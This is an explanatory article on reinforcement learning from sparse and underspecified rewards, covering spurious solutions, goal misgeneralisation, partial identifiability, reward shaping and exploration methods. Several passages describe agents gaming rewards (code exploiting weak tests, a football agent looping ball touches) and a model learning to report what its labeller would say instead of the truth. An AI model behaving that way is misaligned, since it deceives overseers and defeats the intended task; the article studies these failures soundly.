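# Generalisation from sparse and underspecified rewards in reinforcement learning

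## What it means for a reward to be sparse and underspecified

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated maze or a conversation, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In many tasks, the only reward anyone can supply comes at the end and shows just whether the agent succeeded, for example by reaching the exit of the maze or giving the right answer.

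This kind of verdict is easy to compute, but it causes two difficulties. The reward is sparse, because an untrained agent may succeed so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. It is also underspecified, because it doesn't depend on how the agent succeeded, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) named these difficulties and studied them together. They asked how an agent with only this feedback can learn to generalise, that is, to succeed in situations it wasn't trained on.

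### How an agent learns from a verdict

The agent picks each action by a rule called its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Each attempt at the task starts from a context, the input that defines one instance of the task, such as a maze or a question together with the table that holds its answer. The sequence of actions the agent then takes is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which favours quick success. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a factor of 0.99 per step makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Without discounting, and with a verdict as the only reward, the return equals the verdict.

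Most systems in this field use policy-gradient training, which works in rounds. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of trajectories and the algorithm computes the return of each. It then adjusts the parameters to make trajectories with above-average returns more probable and the others less probable. The algorithm scores each trajectory only by its return, without checking whether the trajectory was sensible.

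Language models fit the same scheme. The prompt is the context, the response is the trajectory, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and every token except the last receives no reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check supplies that final reward. Earlier practice scored responses with a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a fixed function that gives a set reward (10 in *Tulu 3*) if the response is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise, while a separate penalty keeps the model being trained close to its starting version. The roughly 30,000 training prompts in that report were mathematics problems, where the function compares the final answer with a reference, and instructions whose constraints a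 program can check. The method has changed little since. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward of 1 when the extracted answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that came before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) extends the list of suitable domains to code with unit tests, formal proofs, database lookups and games. The only failure it expects from such a reward is that a response can pass the check without being correct, for instance when code exploits weak tests.

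### The set of successful trajectories

For a context $x$, let $A(x)$ be the set of all trajectories the agent could produce, and let $A^+(x)$ be the subset that earns the reward. Sparsity and underspecification are both easiest to define in terms of $A^+(x)$.

A reward is sparse when $A^+(x)$ is a very small part of $A(x)$, so that random exploration rarely finds a member of it. $A(x)$ grows quickly with the length of the task. An agent that can move in four directions for ten steps has just over a million possible action sequences, of which perhaps a handful reach the goal. A reward is underspecified when $A^+(x)$ contains both trajectories that succeed in the intended way and spurious trajectories, which succeed by accident or by a shortcut. A reward can be sparse without being underspecified, as with a combination lock that only one sequence opens.

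Some authors instead define sparsity per step. Murphy calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. By this definition, every RLVR reward is sparse, even for a model that answers 90% of prompts correctly. The probability that the current policy assigns to $A^+(x)$ is more useful for training, and it depends on the agent as well as the reward. A weak model can have no successes to learn from under the same check that gives a strong model many.

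With rewards of 0 and 1, a little algebra shows how each property affects the policy gradient. Write $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy produces trajectory $a$ in context $x$. The expected return multiplies each trajectory's probability by its reward and adds up the results. Failures contribute nothing and successes contribute their full probability, which leaves

$$J(x) = \sum_{a \in A^+(x)} \pi(a \mid x).$$

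Training raises this sum. A sparse reward makes this difficult when the policy gives $A^+(x)$ almost no probability, because a batch of samples will then usually contain no success, every return in it will be 0, and the algorithm will have no basis for favouring one trajectory over another. Once the policy puts all its probability on $A^+(x)$, the sum equals 1 and cannot rise further, however the policy divides that probability among the members of the set, so all of it may be on a spurious trajectory. Agarwal and colleagues make the same observation about the standard objective, which depends on the total probability of the successful trajectories and not on how that probability is spread among them.

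### The medal table

The main example comes from semantic parsing, the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a program that computes the answer. In the weakly supervised version, the training data pair each question with its answer but include no programs, so the agent has to find one itself. It receives a reward of 1 if its program returns the right answer when run on the relevant table.

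The table in the example lists seven nations with their ranks and gold and silver medal counts. The United States ranks first with 10 gold and 12 silver, Great Britain second with 9 and 4, and China third with 8 and 11. The question is "Which nation won the most silver medal?", and the answer is "USA". Three short programs return this answer. The last column below shows what each would return for the same question if China had won 13 silver medals instead of 11.

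| Program returns the nation with | Answer on the actual table | Reward | Answer if China had 13 silver medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| the most silver medals | USA | 1 | CHN |
| the most gold medals | USA | 1 | USA |
| the best rank | USA | 1 | USA |

Only the first program answers the question. The other two are spurious programs, but the reward cannot distinguish them from the first because it depends only on whether the output matches "USA", not on what the question means. More data of the same kind may help less than expected. This table ranks nations by gold medals, so the second and third programs would give the same answer on most other tables like it. To learn that "silver" refers to the silver column, the agent needs tables on which a different nation leads in silver, and it needs to apply what it learns from them to this table.

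A maze version of the problem removes the complications of language and tables. Agarwal and Norouzi (2019), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, describe a "blind" agent that cannot see the maze and receives only a written instruction such as "Right, Up, Up, Right". It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Going right, up, up and right reaches the goal, but so does going up, right, right and up, and so does a six-step route that begins with a pointless step left. Only the first route follows the instruction, and because the agent is blind, following instructions is the only skill that will help it in a new maze. Discounting, which favours quicker solutions, would rank the six-step route below the other two, but it cannot separate the correct four-step route from the spurious one.

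### Ties between trajectories, ties between goals, and wrong preferences

In the medal table example, different trajectories within the same context receive the same reward. Such a reward is "underspecified" in the sense that Agarwal and colleagues use the word.

Whole goals can also tie across every environment that the agent meets in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. In the training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same behaviour and earn the full reward. Such goals are confounded in training, and the unintended one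 is a proxy goal. The reward function is correct, since it would still reward only the coin if the coin were in the middle of a level. The ambiguity arises because the training levels never distinguish the two goals. One could say that the reward and the levels together underspecify the goal, but the reward itself is not underspecified.

An agent can learn a proxy goal even when the proxy and the intended goal don't earn exactly the same reward in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent whose training contained the information needed to rule out the proxy. Pursuing the proxy still performed well in training, and they regard that as enough to make goal misgeneralisation possible.

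In the remaining case, the reward is misspecified, meaning that it ranks an unintended behaviour above the intended one instead of tying them. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that receives an extra reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again repeatedly instead of trying to win. Designers often add such rewards because the original reward, here for winning the match, comes too rarely, so an attempt to fix sparsity can cause misspecification. A known safeguard is to assign a number to each state of the game and base the extra reward only on the change in that number from one state to the next (discounting the next state's number if returns are discounted). Repeatedly touching the ball and moving away then brings no net gain, because the agent returns to the state it started in.

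Published work often does not separate these cases. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, but they count a goal that is "poorly specified or under-specified" as misspecified. Agarwal and colleagues warn that underspecified rewards may lead to reward hacking, which Murphy discusses as a consequence of misspecified rewards. In each case the designer may not get the intended behaviour, but the remedies differ. A designer can break a tie between successful trajectories by ranking them on a further criterion, or by adding contexts in which the spurious ones fail. Separating confounded goals requires new environments or information from outside the reward. More contexts or more training will not repair a misspecified reward while it still favours the wrong behaviour, and a more capable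 agent is likely to exploit it more fully.

### Why a perfect training score settles so little

An agent can reach the maximum score in training in all of these cases. If the reward is misspecified, the score measures the wrong thing, and a high score may even be evidence of the wrong behaviour. Ties occur when more than one policy reaches the maximum of a score that measures the right thing.

Training an agent on thousands of contexts does not necessarily remove the ties within each one. A policy that always reads "silver" as "gold" will fail on many tables, but a large neural network does not have to follow one consistent rule. It can produce the right program for some training questions and spurious programs for others, answer all of them correctly, and still have no reliable method for new questions.

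Agarwal and colleagues measured this effect in the maze task. They generated 300 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, each with 14 deadly traps, and set aside a fifth of them for validation. They made the task harder by reversing the order of the instructions. One agent learned only from the instructed path for each maze. A second agent, with the same network, also learned from a fixed number of spurious trajectories that reached the goal without following the instructions. Both agents achieved about 100% success in training. On 300 new mazes, averaged over five runs, the first agent succeeded 92.6% of the time and the second 69.8%.

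The spurious trajectories can explain the gap of nearly 23 points. A failure to find successes is ruled out as the cause because each agent had the correct path for every training maze from the start. The gap shows that spurious trajectories can have a large effect, but because the experimenters added them by hand, it gives little indication of how many spurious successes an agent would pick up through its own exploration.

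The new mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so spurious habits can do damage even without a distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those in use). A held-out set, meaning contexts kept out of policy training, can therefore reveal them. Confounded goals are harder to detect, because a CoinRun agent that always heads right would do well on any number of new levels as long as the coin was still at the right-hand end. If the reward is misspecified, a held-out test that uses the same reward will repeat the error.

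When several policies achieve the same training score, something other than the score has to determine which one training produces. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's parameters that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one results depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and on random effects such as the initial parameter values. Langosco and colleagues reach a similar view. They argue that an agent will competently pursue the wrong goal only if its training is varied enough to teach robust skills and some proxy matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the learner's biases favour the proxy. They expect proxies to have an advantage when they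 rest on simpler features or bring more frequent reward than the intended goal. This is plausible and fits CoinRun, where the agent can go right without recognising a coin, but it is not enough to predict which of several simple proxies a given network will adopt.

Biases can also help the designer. The three medal-table programs are equally long, so preferring short programs would not help choose among them, but preferring programs that mention the same things as the question would select the one that uses the silver column. Agarwal and colleagues learned an auxiliary reward from held-out performance, and it came to favour both short programs and programs that mention the same things as the question.

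An agent can fail in two ways in situations unlike those it was trained in. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently pursues an unintended goal that earned high reward during training. In a capability failure, it loses its competence and gets stuck, acts at random or otherwise does nothing sensible. Shah and colleagues use the first term only when the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose. Langosco and colleagues add that the difference matters for safety because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

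## Working out which goals a reward leaves open

One way to find out which goals a reward leaves open is to ask what an outsider could infer about the intended goal from the rewards in a training run. Often several reward functions fit those data equally well. Some of them can't be told apart even with unlimited data, a problem called partial identifiability.

Most of the theory comes from reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from human data, such as demonstrations of a task, instead of receiving one from a designer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies, for each common kind of data, the differences between reward functions that the data can never reveal. These results are also relevant to hand-written rewards, because a training run only provides the reward's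 values in situations that occur during training.

### What unlimited data cannot reveal

Let $R^*$ be the true reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into the data it would generate. An algorithm that fits the data perfectly may settle on any $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$. Let $g$ be the function that turns a reward function into whatever the user needs from it, such as an optimal policy (one with the highest possible expected return). The ambiguity is harmless if

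$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a user who only wants an optimal policy doesn't need data on the scale of the rewards.

The table gives some of their results. A transition is a step from one state to another through an action, and it is unreachable if the agent can never get to it from its starting states. The next part explains potential shaping.

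| Data | What unlimited data still leave open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits, and most rewards elsewhere | Yes |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action, and rewards on unreachable transitions | Yes |
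| The exact return of each complete episode | Potential shaping that leaves the starting states at zero, and rewards on unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards on impossible transitions only | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything about them except their order and which are zero | Not always |

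Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because, in the noisy model, a person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. The error rate therefore shows how far apart the options are. In one version of the model, a person picks the better option 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. Error-free comparisons give only the order, which is not always enough to choose between options whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of 0 or 3 averages 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. If the best outcome is worth only 1.5, the order is the same, but the gamble averages 0.75, which is worse than a certain 1.

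The other answers in the last column are reassuring, but they hold only while the environment stays the same. In CoinRun, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end differ on transitions in which the agent touches a coin somewhere else. These transitions are unreachable in the table's sense, because every training level has its coin at the right-hand end. A policy that is optimal for one reward is therefore optimal for the other as long as the coin stays there.

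These results also assume that the algorithm correctly models how people produce data. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is never quite true. For instance, most algorithms that learn from demonstrations assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that they do not. An algorithm with a wrong model of the demonstrator may rule out the true reward, which is worse than failing to distinguish it from other rewards.

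### Rewards that differ without changing the goal

Potential shaping, the safeguard that keeps the football-playing agent from touching the ball over and over, changes the numbers in a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state and assigns 0 to states in which an episode ends. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, with discount factor $\gamma$, the new reward is

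$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's transition rules, which determine the state that follows each action. They also proved that any other form of addition can change the optimal policy, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

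The first half of the theorem follows from adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. The step at time $t$ contributes $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$. The first term of each step cancels the second term of the next, which leaves only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. $\Phi(s_n)$ is 0 if the episode has ended, and $\gamma^n$ shrinks towards 0 if it goes on forever. Every complete trajectory from $s_0$ therefore loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies from that state cannot change.

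Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 0.5 and 0. Entering C earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without shaping, the route from A through B to C has a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. With shaping, the step from A to B earns $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$ and the step from B to C earns $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The return is still $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, but the agent receives some of the reward on its first step.

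The subtraction in the formula makes this safe. Suppose the agent can also step back from B to A. Under the shaped reward, that step gives a reward of −0.5, and a round trip from A earns $0.45 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0$. If the designer instead gave a bonus of 0.45 for every arrival at B, the direct route to C would earn 1.35, but going back and forth forever would earn about 2.37, so the optimal policy would never finish the task. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because its designers rewarded progress towards the goal and did not penalise movement away from it.

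The same guarantee limits what shaping can do about underspecified rewards. Shaping changes the return of every complete trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount, so tied trajectories remain tied. No potential can make the program that reads the silver column of the medal table score higher than the one that reads the gold column. An auxiliary reward meant to separate them has to change the ranking, so the guarantee no longer holds. Shaping may still affect which of the tied trajectories an agent finds first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a class of algorithms that estimate the value of each action, shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates.

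### When the transition rules change

Potential shaping is harmless in any environment. Some other differences between rewards are harmless only under one set of transition rules.

A delivery robot can either take a ferry or walk. During training, the ferry lands at the north dock or the south dock with equal probability. Reward X gives 1 at either dock. Reward Y gives 2 at the north dock and nothing at the south dock. Both give 0.8 for walking. The ferry is worth 1 on average under either reward, so an optimal robot always takes it, and an observer cannot tell from its choices which reward it is maximising. Then the currents shift, and the ferry lands at the south dock nine times out of ten. The ferry is still worth 1 under X, but under Y it is worth $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, so a robot maximising Y should walk.

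Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. If the reward can depend on which state follows an action, and the transition rules for that action change, then for any value there is a reward that fits the old data and gives the action that value under the new rules. In the ferry example, such a reward could be larger at the north dock, with a matching penalty at the south dock. The result holds for any data that can be computed from the expected return of each action, including all the usual kinds of demonstration. It does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because reward then cannot be shifted between outcomes.

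Two kinds of data would reduce the ambiguity in this example. The returns of individual trips would distinguish X from Y at once, since landing at the south dock gives a return of 1 under one and 0 under the other. Demonstrations from a second port where the ferry has different odds would also distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues recommend combining sources that leave different ambiguities, but they note that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, which makes data from several environments more promising.

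### Goals that training does not separate

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of how such ties can lead to goal misgeneralisation. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts its developers cannot check, but its central lemma applies to goals in general.

Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ a rival goal, and $\mathcal S$ the set of distributions of situations that the developers use in training. Training has goal-environment ambiguity between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if the two goals have the same optimal policies on every distribution in $\mathcal S$. The rival diverges substantially from $U$ if, on at least one possible distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ falls far short of the best achievable under $U$. The lemma applies to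 training methods that may produce any agent optimal for $U$ on every distribution in $\mathcal S$. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a rival that diverges substantially from it, such a method may produce an agent that shows goal misgeneralisation.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ on every distribution, in training and outside it. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so the method may produce it. On the distribution where the goals diverge, it competently pursues $\tilde U$ and performs very badly according to $U$.

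The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that the training method may produce any such agent. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The lemma therefore shows that developers with no further knowledge of their method cannot rule out the wrong goal. It does not give the probability of that outcome, which could be very rare or almost certain depending on the method's inductive biases. If developers knew that their method always favoured the intended goal, the lemma would not apply to them. The abstract states more broadly that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem behind this claim also requires indifference.

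The lemma applies only to goals that have identical optimal policies in training. It does not cover a proxy that earns slightly less reward than the intended goal, although Shah and colleagues found that an agent can learn such a proxy too. Even when the lemma applies, the agent may never encounter the distribution on which the goals diverge once it is in use.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are both optimal. The two goals give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the reward is misspecified, so under some further conditions on the environment, every agent that is optimal for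 the training reward repeats those mistakes.

### Acting without knowing which goal is right

An agent could account for the ambiguity instead of settling on one reward that fits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

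"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not cover. If it maximises the reward, it drives straight through the lava.

To formalise the alternative, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and compute its reward by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w$ a candidate for the weights the designer really had in mind, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment $\tilde M$. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in training that the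 designer really wants. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the agent's prior belief, $\beta$ is how skilled the agent assumes the designer is, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

There is no lava in the training environment, so the lava feature is 0 in $\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$. The weight on lava drops out of the fraction, and the reward leaves the agent as uncertain about lava as it was before. If the agent plans cautiously, preferring routes that score reasonably well under all the likely candidate rewards, it goes around the lava. The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed gave conflicting readings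 in some places, one indicating grass and the other the target. The agent avoided those places and went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method did much better than following the written reward literally, but they tested it in simulated grid worlds. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because every term of $\tilde Z(w)$ requires working out how an agent would behave under a different reward. They had to approximate it, either by sampling a limited number of rewards or by treating the behaviour that the written reward produces as expert demonstrations. The agent also needs a prior over possible goals. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper on the same approach, requires only that one can state such a prior and roughly compute the result, but even that is hard to do for a language model. A cautious agent will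 also avoid new things that are harmless or useful, unless it can ask someone about them.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use no prior. They collect all the rewards that fit the data into a feasible set and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over this set. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It quantifies what is a yes-or-no question in the framework of Skalse and colleagues.

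In Lazzati and Metelli's demonstration, a simulated person called Alice attaches unknown values to three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by up to 1.64, twice as much. The range includes zero, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. They acknowledge that some problems have no acceptable robust answer without more feedback. Their algorithm also handles only comparisons between two policies.

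The ferry example shows how the two approaches can differ. After the currents shift, taking the ferry loses nothing if X is the true reward but loses $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ if Y is. Walking loses 0.2 under X and nothing under Y. A robot that has to pick one of them and wants to limit its worst loss will walk, however far-fetched Y may be. A robot that considers X nine times as likely as Y and maximises its average reward will take the ferry, which is worth 0.92 on average against 0.8 for walking. With a good prior, the second robot does better on average. If no one can defend a prior, the worst case is easier to justify, but a single implausible reward that nobody has ruled out can then dictate the choice. Neither approach helps if the true goal is missing from the candidates. (Some methods for choosing training environments also minimise the worst-case loss, under the name of minimax regret.)

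### Checking a training set for rival goals

Few developers will compute a feasible set for a large neural network, but they can do a rough version of the same analysis by hand. They start by listing other goals that would earn the same reward in training. Good candidates are goals based on features that always accompany success, such as the position of the coin, or on the judgement of whoever or whatever assigns the reward.

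For each rival goal, the developer then looks for a situation where the best behaviour differs from the best behaviour under the intended goal. A difference in rewards is not enough, since it may only reflect a change of scale or potential-based shaping. Finally, the developer checks whether the training set contains any such situations.

| Intended goal | Rival goal | Situation in which they disagree | Present in training? |
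|---|---|---|---|
| Name the nation with the most silver medals | Name the nation with the most gold medals | A table in which different nations lead in gold and silver | Possibly, but rare if tables rank nations by gold |
| Get the coin | Go to the right-hand end | A level with the coin somewhere else | No |
| Say whether the code is correct | Say what the engineer would say | Code with a bug that the engineer would miss | No, if every label is right |

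If the training set contains situations that distinguish the rival goal from the intended one, the designer can then estimate how much reward the rival loses in them, because an agent can still learn a proxy that fails only occasionally. If there are none, more data of the same kind will not help. In CoinRun, the designer can add levels in which the coin lies elsewhere, and the existing reward will score them correctly. In the code example, if the developers add code with subtle bugs and the same engineer labels it, the labels will be wrong, and training will reward the rival goal over the intended one. The developers first need a better source of labels, such as tests that expose the bugs.

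This check covers only the rival goals the designer lists. The robot's designer could have compared every pair of goals involving grass and dirt without thinking of lava.

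## Finding successful behaviour when reward is rare

Ties between successful behaviours matter only once an agent starts to succeed. If almost every attempt earns a reward of 0, the designer first has to get some successful trajectories into training.

### Why learning stalls

Most RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses and compares their rewards. Response $i$ receives the advantage

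$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If one response in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and becomes more probable, while each wrong response has −0.38 and becomes less probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group has nothing to teach. The same happens when all eight are correct.

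For rewards of 0 and 1, *VeriGate* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ responses in a group receive the same reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that a single response succeeds. With a 2% chance of success and eight responses, the first term is negligible and the second is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so about 85% of groups contain no success and give no gradient. Larger groups help but require more computation. Bringing the share of groups without a success below 5% takes 149 responses per question.

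As a result, a model often makes no progress on a hard prompt for many steps and then abruptly starts solving it, as *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes. Meanwhile, the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version still applies, and *VeriGate* warns that this can make the model drift or even get worse on hard prompts.

Sometimes the model never starts earning reward. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports a run in which the model earned a reward only if its answer matched the reference exactly. The task reward stayed at 0 for several hundred steps. After a change to partial credit for overlapping words, it was 0.23 by the fifth step. Partial credit fixed the sparsity by changing the task, since a wrong answer that shares words with the right one now earns some reward.

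Even a group with one success provides little information about its failures. *HPO* (2026) points out that when successes are rare, the update consists mostly of negative terms, which push the model away from what it did without showing it what to do instead. *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes that every failure in the group also gets the same penalty, whether it was nearly right or nonsense. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* proposes ranking the failures in an all-wrong group so that there is something to compare, but this only helps if the ranking reflects progress. *LEEPS* (2026) instead chooses prompts that are likely to produce both successes and failures, which saves computation but doesn't in itself produce a success on a prompt the model can't solve.

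### Relabelling failures with the goal they reached

A failed attempt at one goal may be a successful attempt at another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" trains a policy that takes the goal as part of its input. The agent attempts a goal and stores every step, together with the goal and the reward, in a replay buffer, a store of past experience used for later training. It then stores the same steps again with a different goal, such as the state in which the attempt ended, and recalculates the rewards so that the attempt counts as a success. The agent trains on both versions and gradually learns to reach many different states, including ones it could not reach on purpose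 at the start.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried this on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row of $n$ bits and the agent has to produce a given pattern. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits (8,192 patterns), but with relabelling it reached 50 bits (about $10^{15}$ patterns). They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it, although half of the training attempts at lifting began with the box already in the gripper. The choice of substitute goal mattered most for sliding, where states reached later in the same attempt worked best.

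The method needs a reward that can be recalculated for any goal and a way to identify a goal that a given state satisfies. The goal must not affect how the environment behaves, and the learning algorithm must be able to use data from attempts at other goals. Robot arm tasks meet these conditions easily because a goal is just a position.

Language makes relabelling harder. Suppose an agent answers the medal-table question, which asks about silver medals, with a program that returns "GBR". To relabel this attempt as a success, someone would have to write a new question that the program answers. Writing a new instruction is simple in the maze with written instructions. If the agent goes left, up and up, a designer can relabel the attempt with the instruction "Left, Up, Up", which matches the path by construction. Relabelling only the destination would not guarantee a match, because the path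 might still contradict the instruction.

### Bonuses for novelty

Another remedy is to reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. A common bonus is $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the state so far and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. With $\alpha = 1$, the first visit gives a bonus of 1 and the hundredth gives 0.1. Unlike potential-based shaping, such a bonus can change which policy is optimal, although its influence fades as the counts grow.

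This assumes that the designer can count states meaningfully and that exploring new ones will lead to success before the agent runs out of time. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a bonus of this kind in their robot experiments. They divided the box's position relative to its target into a grid and tried many values of $\alpha$ and several grid sizes. The best version made some progress on sliding and none on the other tasks. They also argue that novelty can't solve the bit-flipping puzzle for large $n$, because an agent that never repeats a state would still have too many to visit. They tested only one type of bonus, as a baseline in a paper about a different method, so their results don't show that novelty bonuses fail in general.

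Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, explain that language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) explore over whole responses. How much they explore depends mainly on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Many training algorithms also use clipping, which can reduce exploration because it limits how far each update can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. In experiments with random rewards, Chen and colleagues found that clipping made responses less varied.

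### Systematic search and a memory of successes

When actions are discrete and the environment is deterministic, an agent has no reason to try the same trajectory twice. Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, use this fact to train semantic parsers from questions and answers alone. Their method, MAPO, records every partial program whose continuations it has exhausted and only allows steps that lead to untried programs. When a program returns the right answer, MAPO saves it in a memory buffer for that question.

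The search starts before training, with a random policy. Liang and colleagues generated 50,000 programs per question for WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of 18,496 questions about Wikipedia tables, and 1,000 per question for WikiSQL, which is larger but has simpler questions. During training, the search continues with the current policy.

Finding a success isn't enough if the policy then forgets it. Suppose the programs in a question's buffer $B$ have a total probability of 0.001 under the current policy. A batch of 100 fresh samples would contain one of them less than 10% of the time. MAPO instead splits the expected return into a part for the buffer and a part for everything else:

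$$J = \sum_{a \in B} \pi(a)R(a) + \sum_{a \notin B} \pi(a)R(a).$$

The algorithm computes the buffer's part of the gradient directly, or estimates it from samples drawn inside the buffer, and estimates the rest by sampling programs outside it. The successes saved for a question therefore contribute to every update for that question. This changes how precisely the algorithm estimates the gradient, but not what it maximises.

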